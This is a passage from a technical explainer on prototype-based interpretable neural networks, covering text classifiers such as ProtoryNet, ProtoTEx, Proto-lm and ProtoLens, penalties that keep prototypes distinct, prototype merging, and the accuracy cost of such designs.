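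Unlike ProSeNet and ProtoPNet, SESM outputs no similarity score, so the reader has to compare the part selected from the new input with the training examples. Showing different examples would change how the reader understands the head, but it wouldn't change the prediction.

A few well-chosen examples can make a head look more consistent than it is. Bouchacourt and Denoyer tested the consistency of EDUCE's concepts by having a classifier guess from an excerpt which concept had selected it. When they trained EDUCE only to predict the label, the classifier was right for 31% of excerpts from a collection of news stories and 26% from a collection of encyclopedia entries. When they also trained EDUCE to make its concepts recognisable, these figures rose to 78% and 82%. Learning to predict the label was not enough to give each concept a distinct meaning.

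Learned concepts can also match human ones to some degree. Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT on the overall ratings of beers, with extra loss terms to keep its concepts distinct, and then matched five of its ten concepts by hand to appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. With 20-word parts, the selected words had an average F1 score of 45% against the sentences people had marked for these aspects. The best of the earlier rationale models scored 35%, even though the researchers had trained it separately on the ratings for each aspect. When they started with twenty concepts instead of ten, ConRAT's score fell to 33%, so adding more heads does not necessarily make each one easier to understand.

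## How do later text classifiers use prototypes inside pretrained language models?

SESM has to learn its selections from the labels of a single task. Most later text classifiers start from a pretrained language model, which has already learned a lot about word meanings by predicting words in large amounts of text. Their designers add a layer of prototypes and train the combined model on labelled examples. SelfExplain also starts from a pretrained model, but it doesn't compute its label from the explanation. The classifiers below compute the label from similarities to prototypes, and they differ mainly in how much text they compare at once.

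### One prototype for each sentence

Hong and colleagues first described ProtoryNet, their sentence-matching network, in 2020. Hong, Wang and Baek (2023), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectories*, give the final version. A pretrained encoder turns each sentence of a review into a vector of 512 numbers, without access to the other sentences. The network then measures the distance d between each sentence vector and each prototype:

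similarity = exp(−d / 10)

For each sentence, it keeps only the highest similarity and sets the others to zero. In this invented example, a review has three sentences and the network has three prototypes:

| Sentence | "Great food!" | "The service is slow." | "Not worth the money." |
|---|---|---|---|
| We waited an hour for a table. | 0.41 | **0.82** | 0.55 |
| The pizza was delicious. | **0.90** | 0.45 | 0.41 |
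| I would not pay that much again. | 0.37 | 0.55 | **0.74** |

An LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that ProSeNet uses as its encoder, receives the rows (0, 0.82, 0), (0.90, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.74) in order. Hong and colleagues call such a sequence a prototype trajectory. The reader sees a complaint about the wait, then praise for the food, then a complaint about the price. The LSTM can learn to give the last row the most weight, whereas a weighted sum of the same similarities, as in ProSeNet, would be the same in any order.

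Choosing a single prototype creates the same obstacle to gradient descent as choosing words for a rationale. To avoid it, Hong and colleagues multiply the similarities by at least a million before applying a softmax. With a factor of one million, a lead of only 0.0001 gives the best prototype e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the runner-up. The softmax therefore puts almost all the weight on one prototype but remains smooth. Accuracy was about 1% lower than when the LSTM received all the similarities.

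ProtoryNet's label depends only on which prototypes match and how closely. If "We waited two hours" had the same nearest prototype at the same distance as "We waited an hour", it would have the same effect on the label. However, the LSTM is a complex network, so the reader can't use a fixed weight to see how much a match counted. Hong and colleagues use a separate method to summarise the patterns the LSTM has learned.

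A sentence can also contain two opinions, as in "Pizza is good but service is extremely slow." This sentence gets only one prototype, so the explanation leaves out either the praise or the complaint unless some prototype covers both.

### A prototype for the absence of propaganda

*ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses prototypes to classify news sentences, about a third of which contain propaganda. It takes its prototype layer from Li and colleagues' digit classifier and uses BART, a pretrained transformer, as the encoder. It compares the whole input with each prototype.

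Sentences with propaganda have recognisable features, such as loaded words or exaggeration, while the other sentences may have nothing in common except that they lack these features. If every prototype stood for propaganda, the network could recognise a sentence without propaganda only by its distance from all of them. Das and colleagues therefore use 19 prototypes for propaganda and one negative prototype for everything else.

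Training alternates between two loops. In the first, only the prototypes move, each towards its nearest training sentence of the same class. In the second, the prototypes stay fixed while the encoder and the final layer change to reduce classification errors and draw each training sentence towards the nearest prototype of its class. Both loops alternate between the two classes, so that the harmless sentences form a cluster around the negative prototype. Classification errors move the prototypes directly in ProSeNet, but here they affect them only through the encoder. When the encoder changes, the training sentences move, and the prototypes then follow them.

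The full method reached an F1 score of 64% on sentences with propaganda. A version without the negative prototype or the alternating loops reached 40%, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the negative prototype.

ProtoTEx predicts a label using only the input's distances to the prototypes. Das and colleagues set the constant term in the final layer to zero so that nothing else could affect the result. They represent each prototype by the training sentences closest to it. Unlike ProSeNet, ProtoTEx has no projection step, so the encodings of these sentences can differ from the prototype.

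In one example, the input describes a scandal that "has set off a feeding frenzy". ProtoTEx correctly labels it as propaganda and retrieves a sentence in which Americans see an investigation as a "witch hunt". The comparison helps once the reader notices the two loaded phrases, but the model doesn't highlight them. Das and colleagues added the highlights in their published example by hand.

The negative prototype makes a weaker explanation because it can only show the reader the same ordinary sentences for every input. Das and colleagues expect examples from such a broad background class to provide "only weak, noisy evidence".

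### Weighting the words before the comparison

*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) adds word highlights to this kind of model. A small network scores each token (a word or part of a word) based on its vector from the language model. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the weighted average of the token vectors represents the text. For example, if the words in "the film dazzles" have scores of 0, 1 and 3, their weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the vector for "dazzles" makes up most of the average.

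Proto-lm compares this average with every prototype and turns each distance into a similarity. A final layer computes the class scores from these similarities alone, so here too the label depends only on the prototypes. Each prototype belongs to a class, and two loss terms work much like ProtoPNet's cluster and separation costs. The best settings gave classification error only 10% to 30% of the total weight in the loss and these two terms the rest. On film reviews, giving classification error more weight reduced both accuracy and prototype quality.

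To show a prototype, Xie and colleagues find the training text of the same class with the nearest weighted average and highlight its words by their attention weights. Proto-lm computes only one set of weights for each text and compares every prototype with the same average, so the highlighted words in the two texts are not matched phrases, although they look like them. If "superb acting" and "dull plot" are both highlighted in a review, a reader can't tell which phrase made the review resemble a given prototype.

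Proto-lm also uses many prototypes. With one large language model, its accuracy generally rose with the number of prototypes, up to about 1,000. A reader who sees only the closest few may miss much of the sum that determines the label.

### A separate span for each prototype

*Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) presents ProtoLens, a network that selects a different span of the input for each prototype. One of its two main components extracts these spans, and the other ties the prototypes to real sentences. The later conference paper, *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025), describes the same two components.

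ProtoLens first slides a short window along the text, typically five words long. It encodes the contents of each window separately and measures their cosine similarity to a prototype. This gives a series of similarities with peaks where the text resembles the prototype. A small network then describes the series as a mixture of bell curves, each with a centre μ and a width σ. The centre and width determine how strongly to select position x:

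mask value = (R + σ − |μ − x|) / R, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The constant R controls how gradually the span ends. If μ is 10 and both σ and R are 2, positions 8 to 12 get a value of 1, positions 7 and 13 get 0.5, and all others get 0. Wei and Zhu define the mask as a list of zeros and ones, but this formula gives words at the edges fractional values, so the highlighted span may not be exactly the text that the model used.

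ProtoLens applies the mask to the text, encodes the result and compares it with the prototype. Logistic regression then computes the label from the similarities. For a positive review of a crime comedy, Wei and Zhu report these matches:

| Span from the review | A sentence shown for the prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highly entertaining flick | Overall, this is a fun film | 0.708 | 0.985 | 0.70 |
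| some great actors playing these characters | The acting by all of these actors is very good. | 0.730 | 0.931 | 0.68 |
| crime comedy that's often very funny | This film had some very funny moments. | 0.549 | 0.247 | 0.14 |

This explanation is like SCNpro's, but the spans can vary in length and the encoder is a pretrained language model. The label again depends only on similarities to prototypes.

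Wei and Zhu show the reader three training sentences for each prototype, but the model compares the span with the prototype itself, which is at best the average of those sentences. To choose the sentences, they group the training sentences into clusters and keep the 50 most central sentences of each cluster as candidates. During training, they repeatedly find the three candidates most similar to each prototype and move the prototype towards the average of those three. If the prototype is far away, it moves only a fixed distance, which prevents abrupt changes. Showing three sentences makes the common theme easier to recognise than showing one would.

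Some matches are doubtful. In a negative review of a disaster film, ProtoLens selected "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" and matched it to a prototype with sentences such as "I had to force myself to sit through it." The similarity was 0.676 and the weight was −0.809, so the phrase counted strongly against the film. But the phrase isn't a complaint, and it could be a compliment in another review.

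### From classification to open-ended generation

All of these models choose from a fixed list of labels. Wei and Zhu write that adapting ProtoLens to translation or summarisation might require major changes to its architecture. Some newer designs are also classifiers. *ProtoSiTex* (2025) matches parts of sentences so it can assign several labels to one hotel review, and *Language Model Meets Prototypes* (Wen, 2025) describes a prototype framework based on graph attention.

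Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, use prototypes to explain how larger language models classify a text. They train a second model, ProtoSurE, to imitate models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, with up to 8 billion parameters. ProtoSurE splits the text into sentences, compares each sentence with 10 to 100 prototypes and adds up the results. It learns from the large model's labels instead of the correct ones, and from estimates of which words influenced the large model's predictions.

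ProtoSurE's explanations of the large model are post-hoc, because only ProtoSurE's own label depends on the prototypes. The two models agreed on 89.6% of labels on average, so in about one case in ten, ProtoSurE's explanation is for a label that the large model did not choose.

In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply prototypes to text generation. Their model, PRISM, chooses one token at a time, like an ordinary language model, and breaks down each choice into contributions from prototypes. They trained versions with up to 1.6 billion parameters. With 16,384 prototypes and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a direct copy of ProtoPNet's final layer would have been too large, at more than 800 million weights. PRISM's prototypes add about 26 million weights.

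The saving comes from reusing the language model's own output layer. Before each new token, the transformer produces a vector z that summarises the text so far, and a matrix W turns z into a score for every token in the vocabulary. PRISM measures the cosine similarity between z and each prototype and keeps the highest positive values, up to 32 of them in the largest models. It multiplies each of these prototypes by its similarity a and adds up the results. The difference between z and this sum is the residual r. The token scores are then:

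Wz = Wr + a₁(Wp₁) + a₂(Wp₂) + … + aₖ(Wpₖ)

Each product Wp shows which tokens a prototype makes more likely. One prototype, for example, makes "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership" more likely. The training texts that activate it most include passages ending in "a sense of", so a reader can see both the similar training texts and their effect on the next word.

The equation holds for any set of prototypes, even random ones, because r is defined as whatever the prototypes leave over, so the equation alone doesn't show that the prototypes matter. The explanation is informative only if this residual is small, so PRISM's training loss penalises its size. In a small model trained on simple children's stories, Ley and colleagues found that removing the residual raised the prediction loss from 1.25 to 1.89, while removing the prototypes raised it to 9.33. The prototypes therefore carried most of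 the information, but the output also depended on the residual.

Training also has to keep the prototypes close to real text, so PRISM adapts Li and colleagues' evidence and clustering terms. In one story, the prototype that contributed most to the word "cake" favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter" when the model was trained with these terms, but "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" when it was trained without them. Adding the terms hardly changed the prediction loss. PRISM has no projection step, because a training passage has only one next word, whereas a prototype has to represent the range of words that could follow similar passages.

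PRISM works less well on a language model that has already been trained, so it is mainly a way to build new models rather than explain existing ones. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to a trained model and trained it further, the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest training example reached at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 when they trained everything together from the start.

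*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) also generates text with prototypes, but uses them to pass information between words. In each layer, 32 prototypes replace self-attention. A word adds information to the channels whose prototypes resemble its vector, and later words retrieve it in the same way. Each channel keeps a running average in which older information fades. Some prototypes came to represent concepts such as "woman". But the prototypes are not tied to training examples, so they can't explain a prediction by showing similar examples, as prototypes normally do.

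### Context inside a word's vector

Like SelfExplain's phrase vectors, a word's vector in any transformer can contain information from other words. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for praise and one for complaint, and that in the pizza review "good" starts at (2, 0) and "slow" at (0, 3). If a layer gives "good" a new vector made of 60% of its old vector and 40% of the vector for "slow", the result is (1.2, 1.2), which represents praise and complaint equally. A prototype for complaints could match this vector, and the explanation would then highlight "good" as a reason for a negative label.

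This mixing can be extreme. Das and colleagues compared ProtoTEx with an ordinary BART classifier that uses only the vector of a marker at the end of the text. The marker is the same for every input, so anything in its vector that distinguishes one input from another must come from the other words. The classifier still reached an F1 score of 65% on sentences with propaganda.

How much this affects an explanation depends on what the encoder receives:

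| Model | What it compares with a prototype | Text that can affect the compared vector |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoryNet | one sentence | that sentence |
| ProtoTEx | the whole input | the whole input |
| Proto-lm | a weighted average of token vectors | the whole input |
| ProtoLens | a selected span | the span, if masking comes before encoding |
| PRISM | the vector before the next token | all the preceding text |

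Mixing does little harm in ProtoTEx, which doesn't attribute its predictions to particular words. It is a bigger problem in Proto-lm, whose highlights suggest which words were responsible. A high attention weight shows that the model used the vector at that position, but the useful information in that vector may have come from other positions. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that Proto-lm can be only as interpretable as its underlying language model.

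PRISM has a similar problem. Two passages that end in "a sense of" may activate the same prototype because of those three words or because of something earlier in both texts. PRISM's prototypes are also only at the output, so they don't show how the preceding layers (48 in the largest version) produced the vector.

ProtoLens comes closest to comparing a self-contained piece of text. In the published formula, the mask removes the other words before the encoder processes the span, so those words can influence the result only through the choice of span. But Wei and Zhu also say the masks refine the "token embeddings", the vectors for individual tokens. If these vectors had already been through the encoder, they would still contain context from the whole review.

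Encoding a part separately removes context that its words often need. In the review "I expected the food to be terrible. It wasn't.", ProtoryNet would have to find a prototype for "It wasn't" without any information about what "it" was or what it wasn't. A transformer that reads both sentences together can classify the second as praise, but its vector for "It wasn't" then depends on the first sentence, which the highlighted match would leave out.

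## How are prototypes kept distinct from one another?

A network can learn nearly the same prototype more than once, whatever it compares with its prototypes. Its explanation for labelling the pizza review negative might then list "service is really slow", "service was so slow" and "really slow service" as three reasons, although they are one piece of evidence counted three times.

The usual training terms do little to prevent duplicate prototypes. Suppose ProSeNet has one prototype for slow service with a weight of 2.0, and a review has a similarity of 0.8 to it. The prototype adds 1.6 to the score for "negative". Two identical prototypes with weights of 1.2 and 0.8 would add 0.96 and 0.64, also 1.6 in total. The classification error is therefore the same, and so is the penalty on the weights, which adds up their sizes. The evidence term stays low as long as each copy lies near a real review.

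The clustering term does not move the spare copy to a group of reviews that no prototype covers well, even though that move would lower the term. The term measures only the distance from each review to its nearest prototype, so its gradient pulls only that prototype toward the review.

Ming and colleagues often found similar or even duplicate prototypes once the number of prototypes exceeded two or three times the number of classes. Their two-class review model started far above that level, with fifty times as many prototypes as classes.

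### Pushing the vectors apart

ProSeNet's diversity penalty adds up a cost for every pair of prototypes that lie closer together than a threshold, d_min:

D = Σ max(0, d_min − ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖)²

With d_min set to 1, the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36 for two prototypes at a distance of 0.4, only 0.01 at a distance of 0.9, and zero at a distance of 1 or more. A small increase in distance also lowers the penalty six times as fast at 0.4 as at 0.9, so the penalty pushes closer prototypes apart more strongly.

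The threshold determines how strongly two prototypes can respond to the same input. If a review's vector coincides with one prototype, another prototype at a distance of 1 scores 0.37, while one at a distance of 2 scores 0.02. Ming and colleagues used a threshold of 1 for car faults and proteins and 2 for heartbeats. A larger threshold also shortens explanations because fewer prototypes respond to each input.

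The penalty's coefficient was 0.01, so a pair of identical prototypes adds at most 0.01 to the loss when d_min is 1. With 100 prototypes there are 4,950 pairs, so the penalty would add 49.5 if all 100 were identical.

Projection can partly undo the separation between prototypes. If two prototypes are nearest to the same training review, projection moves both onto it and they become identical. Keeping them well apart beforehand makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The penalty is largest when the distance between two prototypes is zero, but it has no gradient there to move identical prototypes apart.

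Ming and colleagues trained networks of various sizes with and without the penalty. On proteins, the penalty improved accuracy at every size. On restaurant reviews, it helped only when there were many prototypes. The difference makes sense if duplicates waste capacity. The protein task has 100 families to recognise, so each duplicate may leave a family without a prototype, whereas a two-class review model can have a few duplicates and still cover both classes.

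They also compared two review networks with 100 prototypes each, one trained with the penalty and one without, by plotting every prototype's similarity to a set of test reviews. Without the penalty, most prototypes had similar patterns of scores, which indicates near-duplicates. With it, high scores were rarer and different prototypes responded to different reviews. This is good evidence that the penalty spreads the vectors out. It doesn't show that a person would find the prototypes different, because the same encoder produces all the similarities.

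### Pushing the selections apart

SESM has no stored prototype vectors to push apart, so Zhang and colleagues apply a similar penalty to the selection masks of its heads:

diversity penalty = Σ max(0, d_min − ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the masks that two heads produce for the same input, and d_min is 2. Each position in a finished mask is 0 or 1, so it contributes 1 to the squared distance if the masks differ there and 0 if they agree. The squared distance is therefore just the number of positions at which the masks differ. For the five-word complaint "slow rude service yet again", the penalty works out as follows:

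| One head's mask | Another head's mask | Positions that differ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11100 | 11100 | 0 | 2 |
| 11100 | 11000 | 1 | 1 |
| 11100 | 11010 | 2 | 0 |
| 11111 | 00000 | 5 | 0 |

In the third row, one head selects "slow rude service" and the other selects "slow rude yet". These selections share two of their three words and express the same complaint, but the penalty is zero. The threshold also doesn't grow with the length of the input. In a protein of 512 amino acids, the selections of two heads could differ at only two positions without a penalty.

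Zhang and colleagues argue that SESM's parts are more comprehensive than SelfExplain's phrases, which can overlap because no loss term keeps them distinct. But SESM's penalty would also allow nested phrases such as "the good soup" and "good", since their masks, 111 and 010, differ in two positions.

The last row of the table shows a more serious failure that the diversity penalty does not prevent. Zhang and colleagues noticed that training occasionally failed, with some heads selecting the whole sequence and the others selecting nothing. A full mask and an empty one differ at every position, so the penalty treats them as completely distinct. The model can still predict well, because a head that selects everything makes it an ordinary classifier, but its explanation is useless.

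Zhang and colleagues therefore added a locality term, which sums the fraction of the sequence that each head selects. For a ten-word review and two heads, the term is 1 + 0 = 1 if one head selects every word and the other selects none. It is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 if each head selects three words, so training now favors short selections. However, it is also 1 if each head selects five words. The term limits the total amount of selected text but doesn't directly require the heads to divide it between them, and a head that selects nothing lowers the term.

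SESM's third term, stability, keeps each head consistent from one input to the next. It takes the encoded parts that a head selected from all the inputs in a training batch and compares them in pairs:

stability penalty = Σ (1 − cos(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The penalty is 0 for two parts whose vectors point in the same direction and 1 for two at right angles. The batch contains inputs with different labels, so the penalty discourages a head from selecting praise for the service in one review and complaints about it in another. It favours heads that each represent one kind of evidence. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding for heartbeats, where four of the eight heads each pointed fairly clearly to a different class.

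The heartbeat heads also show how much overlap the diversity penalty allows, since the eight heads represent fewer than eight separate concepts. The paper describes heads 2, 5 and 8 as all selecting crests in the signal, and heads 3 and 4 as both selecting a raised wave, which is lower in head 4. These heads aren't exact duplicates, since head 2 mostly indicates normal beats and head 5 a fusion of normal and ventricular beats.

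Adding heads made the overlap worse. SESM performed best with 8 heads on heartbeats and 16 on proteins, and adding more made little difference. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the surplus heads became similar to each other, which raised the diversity penalty. Because finished masks incur this penalty only if they differ in fewer than two positions, the surplus heads must have been selecting almost exactly the same elements, or almost nothing. The penalty evidently did not prevent this when there was nothing useful left to select. The paper reports no experiment that removes the diversity, stability and locality terms one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

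### Why ProtoPNet separates classes but not parts

ProtoPNet's cluster cost draws images towards prototypes of their own class, and its separation cost pushes them away from those of other classes. Both use only the smallest squared distance between any cell z of an image and any prototype p of the relevant classes, averaged over the training images:

cluster cost = average of (min ‖z − p‖² over prototypes of the same class)

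separation cost = −average of (min ‖z − p‖² over prototypes of other classes)

The cluster and separation costs both allow duplicate prototypes within a class. An image has a low cluster cost if it is close to just one prototype of its own species, so the other nine can be anywhere, including in the same place as the first. The separation cost compares images only with prototypes of other species, so it doesn't push prototypes of the same species apart.

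ProtoPNet's training may favour duplicates. In the first stage, every prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own class, so the network can't give a woodpecker's head a higher weight than its wing, even if the head is a much better clue. But it can learn several head prototypes, and because each adds its own similarity score, two copies double the head's contribution.

In an example from *This Looks Like That*, the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a cardinal are all heads, and the three nearest to a Florida jay are all wings. The paper presents this as a sign of a well-organised latent space, since each prototype matches the correct part of the bird. But someone who asked why the bird is a cardinal would get essentially the same reason three times.

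### Setting directions at right angles

One remedy is to make the prototypes of a class orthogonal, meaning their vectors are at right angles. *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces TesNet, which does this for whole prototypes. TesNet measures similarity by the angle between vectors instead of the distance, so orthogonal prototypes have a similarity of zero.

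*Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) extends the idea to pieces of a prototype. Each of its prototypes consists of four or nine parts that can move relative to one another, so that a prototype can still match a bird in a different pose. The paper reports that such parts often became duplicates within one prototype when training did nothing to prevent it. Its orthogonality penalty therefore covers every pair of parts in a class, whether or not they belong to the same prototype:

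orthogonality penalty = Σ ‖PPᵀ − r²I‖²

The rows of the matrix P are the part vectors of one class, r is their common length, and the sum runs over the classes. PPᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of parts. The target r²I has r² on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The diagonals always match because every part has length r. For vectors of length 1, the penalty for each pair is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between them. It is highest for identical vectors, falls to a quarter of that at 60 degrees, and reaches zero at 90 degrees.

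ProSeNet's penalty stops once two prototypes are far enough apart, but an orthogonality penalty continues until their vectors are orthogonal. This can be too strict, because two parts of the same bird may share a colour or texture, and making their vectors orthogonal removes this shared information from the comparison.

The number of dimensions also limits how many prototypes can be orthogonal, or at right angles to one another. A space of 128 dimensions allows at most 128. That is enough for the ten prototypes of one species, but ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes could not all be orthogonal, even in its largest space of 512 dimensions.

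### Sharing prototypes between classes

Separating the classes can create redundant prototypes. Many sparrows have similar eyes, but ProtoPNet gives each species its own prototypes and pushes them away from other species' images. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) point out in *ProtoPShare* that the network can end up with two prototypes for nearly the same eye that lie far apart in latent space. A penalty on prototypes that are close together would not prevent this duplication.

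Elhadri and colleagues trace much of the redundancy in early models to this fixed allotment of prototypes per class, because some parts distinguish groups of classes rather than single ones. ProtoPShare begins with the same allotment, ten prototypes per species, and then merges similar ones. To find them, it compares how two prototypes score the training images instead of how close their vectors are:

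similarity of two prototypes = 1 / Σ (score of the first − score of the second)²

ProtoPShare computes the similarity of two prototypes as 1 divided by the sum of the squared differences between their scores on the training images. Suppose one prototype scores three images at 4, 1 and 3, and another scores them at 4, 1 and 2. The squared differences add up to 1, so the similarity is 1. A third prototype that scores them at 1, 4 and 1 has a similarity of only 1/22, or about 0.05, to the first. At each step, ProtoPShare merges a small percentage of the most similar pairs. It deletes one prototype of each pair, adds its weights to those of the other, and briefly retrains the last layer.

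In one case, the method merged eighteen prototypes from seventeen species into a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings. At least one species must therefore have had two of the original prototypes.

Rymarczyk and colleagues tested the method by reducing 2,000 bird prototypes to 400. With one common encoder, the merged network reached 74.7% accuracy. A ProtoPNet trained with only two prototypes per species reached 72.6%, and a network whose classes shared 400 prototypes from the start reached 68.3%. Learning many prototypes and merging them afterwards worked better than learning few. Merging by distance in latent space did about as well at first, but accuracy dropped faster as the number of prototypes fell.

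Merging prototypes at random also worked surprisingly well, even after it had removed half of them. This is perhaps the clearest sign of how much redundancy ProtoPNet contains, since random merging should badly hurt a network whose prototypes all had different functions.

Rymarczyk and colleagues prove a theorem, modelled on the one for projection, about when merging prototypes leaves a prediction unchanged. The theorem requires the merged prototypes to be close together in latent space, but the method is mainly meant to find similar prototypes that are not close together there, so the measured accuracy supports the method better than the theorem does.

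ProtoPNet also has a pruning step, which deletes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes. These prototypes usually show background. Ten copies of a woodpecker's head would all remain, because their nearest patches all come from woodpeckers. The step can also remove useful prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues judged that about 30% of the deleted prototypes showed significant parts of a bird rather than background.

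### Building competition into the network

Other image networks reduce duplication through their structure. ProtoPool keeps one pool of prototypes for all classes and learns which classes use which prototypes. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, where each branching point tests whether a part is present. Testing the same part again later on a path would add little information, so the tree structure encourages different prototypes along each path.

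*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) describes how PIP-Net uses a softmax to make an image patch's similarities to all the prototypes add up to 1. If one prototype has a similarity of 0.9, the others share the remaining 0.1. Two identical prototypes could therefore reach at most 0.5 each. PIP-Net is also trained to keep most of its final weights at zero, so each class depends on few prototypes.

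ProtoPool also changes how it scores a match, by subtracting a prototype's average similarity over the whole image from its highest similarity. A prototype for a bird's head might have similarities of 4.6, 1.4, 0.8 and 0.9 in four cells, which gives 4.6 − 1.9 = 2.7. A prototype for blue sky, with similarities of 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 3.6, gets only 0.1. This discourages the model from using several prototypes for the background.

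Soria and colleagues measured how many prototypes an explanation must list, starting with the most active, to guarantee the prediction. On bird photographs, the average was 314 for ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. Much of ProtoPool's advantage probably comes from having fewer prototypes, since its list still contained about 31% of them. Soria and colleagues note that pruning or merging prototypes would shorten the lists for any of these models.

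### Different vectors, different meanings?

Most of these methods make prototypes differ in their vectors or scores, but a reader cares whether they differ in meaning. Researchers often treat the two kinds of difference as equivalent. For example, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* lists a metric that averages the distances between a class's prototypes, and it takes a larger average as a sign that the prototypes show distinct parts of the object.

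The average distance between prototypes can be large even when many of them are duplicates. If five of a class's ten prototypes coincide at one point and the other five at a distant point, 25 of the 45 pairs are far apart, so the average is large although the class has only two different prototypes.

Large distances can also separate prototypes that people consider alike. Rymarczyk and colleagues tested this with 57 people, who gave 285 answers. Each question asked which of two pairs of prototypes was more consistent, the pair with the most similar scores on the training images or the pair closest in latent space. People chose the pair with similar scores in 195 answers and the pair close in latent space in 61, and they couldn't decide in 29. Similarity of scores therefore matched people's judgments better than distance in latent space did.

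The same caution applies to the angles between prototypes. Wang and colleagues show that TesNet's prototypes are almost uncorrelated, while ProtoPNet's are correlated. In a network for detecting forged faces, *Beyond Shortcut Learning* (2026) measured average absolute cosine similarities of about 0.0002 and 0.0005 in two sets of 128 prototypes and concluded that redundancy was minimal. These measurements confirm that the orthogonality constraints worked. But training adjusted the same quantity, so the measurements can't show whether two orthogonal prototypes depict the same facial part, such as a cheek.

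In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) use a more independent test. They check which body parts each prototype highlights in bird photographs where people have marked 15 parts. Their Coverage score is high if most prototypes fall on some part and most parts have a prototype. Their Diversity score is high if prototypes on the same part highlight different pixels and if the prototypes are spread evenly over the parts. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

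In one of Lin and Wright's examples, six of ten ProtoPNet prototypes for a species showed nearly identical wing patterns. In another, for the American goldfinch, five of the ten showed background. Their network, DAPL, gives each of a class's ten prototypes a separate attention head that processes the image differently. Each prototype is compared only with the output of its own head. An extra loss term trains each head to match its own prototypes better than those of other heads.

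| Network | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet, which ties prototypes more closely to pixels | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with foreground training | 0.596 | 0.427 |

PixPNet's prototypes are the most diverse but miss many of the marked parts, so one score is not enough to compare the methods. The last two rows show that most of DAPL's gain in Diversity over ProtoPNet came from foreground training, and a smaller part from separate heads. Foreground training penalises prototypes for responding to the background, and it needs an outline of the bird in every training image.

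The results were less clear on forged faces. Separate heads roughly doubled Coverage, from 0.288 to between 0.567 and 0.654. Diversity was 0.312 for ProtoPNet and between 0.294 and 0.378 for the three versions of DAPL without foreground training, so one version was slightly less diverse than ProtoPNet.

In Lin and Wright's experiments, strengthening the extra loss term improved Coverage on birds only up to a point. Coverage rose from 0.523 at a strength of 0.01 to 0.600 at 0.5, then fell to between 0.434 and 0.579 at strengths of 1 and above. Lin and Wright suggest that the stronger term forced prototypes to differ in ways that no longer matched natural visual patterns.

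Even these scores depend on the highlighted regions, which may not be the pixels that produced a match. The scores also require data with marked parts, which most text datasets lack. The closest equivalent for text is Bouchacourt and Denoyer's test of how recognisable EDUCE's concepts are.

The penalties in this section also don't prevent a single prototype from standing for several things, such as wings in some photographs and branches in others. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) looks for such prototypes by finding those whose matching image patches fall into very dissimilar groups. People then sort the patches into two concepts, and the system splits the prototype into one for each concept.

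## How much accuracy does a prototype explanation cost?

A prototype network must keep its prototypes distinct and close to real training examples and, in most designs, compute its label only from similarities to those prototypes. An ordinary network doesn't have these constraints. Researchers disagree about whether such constraints must make a network less accurate.

Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the papers on Li and colleagues' digit classifier and on ProtoPNet, argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones. ProtoPNet was less accurate than the best image classifiers of its time, but *This Looks Like That* suggests that more extensive training might narrow the gap.

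Elhadri and colleagues list uncompetitive accuracy among the problems they found in their survey of 53 papers, and they attribute it to the design. A network like ProtoPNet bases its decision on a fixed number of local features of a fixed size and doesn't take into account how these features relate to one another. It also can't count how many times a feature appears, so it may not distinguish a bird with two spots from one with five.

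Both positions can be right. Rudin's is about what is possible, and for any given task, one interpretable model that matches the best opaque one would be enough to support it. Elhadri and colleagues describe existing models, relying on other researchers' reported results rather than their own measurements. Most experiments address the narrower question of how much accuracy a network loses when its designers add prototypes to the same encoder.

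### The same encoder with and without prototypes

Ming and colleagues' 2019 results show a small loss of accuracy for ProSeNet. The table gives accuracy in percent for the versions with a bidirectional LSTM. A second number, where given, is the standard deviation over ten random splits of the data.

| Task | ProSeNet | Encoder alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 97.7 | 98.0 | −0.3 |
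| Proteins | 97.0 ± 0.2 | 97.4 ± 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Reviews, two classes | 95.5 ± 0.2 | 95.7 ± 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Reviews, five classes | 61.0 ± 0.3 | 61.1 ± 0.3 | −0.1 |

The protein gap is twice the standard deviation of either model, so it is probably real. The gap on five-class reviews could easily be due to chance. For heartbeats, Ming and colleagues give no measure of spread. On vehicle faults, ProSeNet had slightly lower recall than a plain LSTM (0.473 compared with 0.479) but slightly higher mean average precision (0.759 compared with 0.751).

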